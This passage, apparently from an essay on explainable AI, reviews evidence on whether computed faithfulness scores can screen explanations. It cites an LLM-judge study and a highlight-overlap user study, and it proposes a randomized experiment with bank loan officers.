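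How well a language model judges explanations depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three models as judges of explanations for refused requests. They approved nearly everything when asked whether the reasons were true. When asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, the best judge rated a working explanation above a failing one 97% of the time, and the weakest did so 67% of the time. Only an exact check could show which judge was reliable. The bank doesn't need a judge for its counterfactual explanations, since it can check them with its own model.

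### Screening without ranking

Defenders of computed scores can accept most of these results and still argue that a score is useful if it screens out bad explanations, even if it can't rank good ones. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends that every explanation pass automatic faithfulness checks before people see it, because an experiment with unfaithful explanations might measure only a placebo effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also keep the scores for debugging.

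Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, come closest to testing this. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a highlight was supposed to mark that stretch. The researchers shifted the highlight so that it overlapped the right stretch by a set amount:

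| Overlap | AI's choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Rejecting the two worst highlights would have removed explanations that left people close to guessing, but ranking those two against each other would not have helped. This supports the first half of the defenders' claim. The second half remains open because the difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, with an interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. People were also poor at noticing bad highlights. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants still said they understood how the AI worked.

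An evaluator who hadn't run the experiment might have accepted an overlap of 70%, so setting a sensible pass mark may require a user study. Baer and colleagues also knew exactly which stretch mattered, while a bank would have to rely on faithfulness scores that can contradict each other. Their participants predicted an AI's output, the kind of task that gave misleading results in the food experiments, and there was no comparison group without explanations.

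Some evidence also counts against screening explanations by computed scores. Any faithfulness check should reject randomly highlighted words, yet in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, random highlighting came with a seven-point gain in accuracy. Screening on the wrong score can also let worthless explanations through. For example, Vilone and Longo's empty rule list got a perfect score for robustness.

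### A study that would test the claim

If the screening claim is right, people should do worse with explanations that fail the screen than with those that pass, and among those that pass, a higher score should make no useful difference. To test both predictions, the bank could prepare a dozen versions of a three-feature explanation with the same layout. Some would come from LIME and SHAP with plenty of samples, and some from LIME with too few. Others would have random weights or belong to another applicant. The bank would choose the score and the pass mark before any officer saw an explanation.

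It would then assign officers at random to versions that fail, barely pass or pass easily, or to no explanation. Everyone would decide the same applications with the same advice, a quarter of it wrong. Showing that the two passing groups differ by less than three percentage points would take about 3,000 decisions in each, assuming officers are right about 80% of the time and there is no real difference. Four groups of that size would need 12,000 decisions, or 300 officers deciding 40 applications each. Detecting differences in how many of the model's mistakes officers catch would take more decisions, since only the quarter with wrong advice would count.

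If officers did worse with the failing versions and equally well with both passing groups, the claim would hold for this task. If they did just as well with the failing versions, the screen would be rejecting usable explanations. If they did best with the versions that passed easily, the score could also rank good explanations, which is more than its defenders claim. Comparing the failing versions with no explanation would show whether they made officers do worse or just didn't help.

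The bank would then have to repeat the test on another task with the same score and pass mark, because the metrics in Liedeker and colleagues' study related to ratings differently in each data set. If every new task needed its own pass mark, the bank would have to run an experiment to set each one, and the scores would save it very little work.
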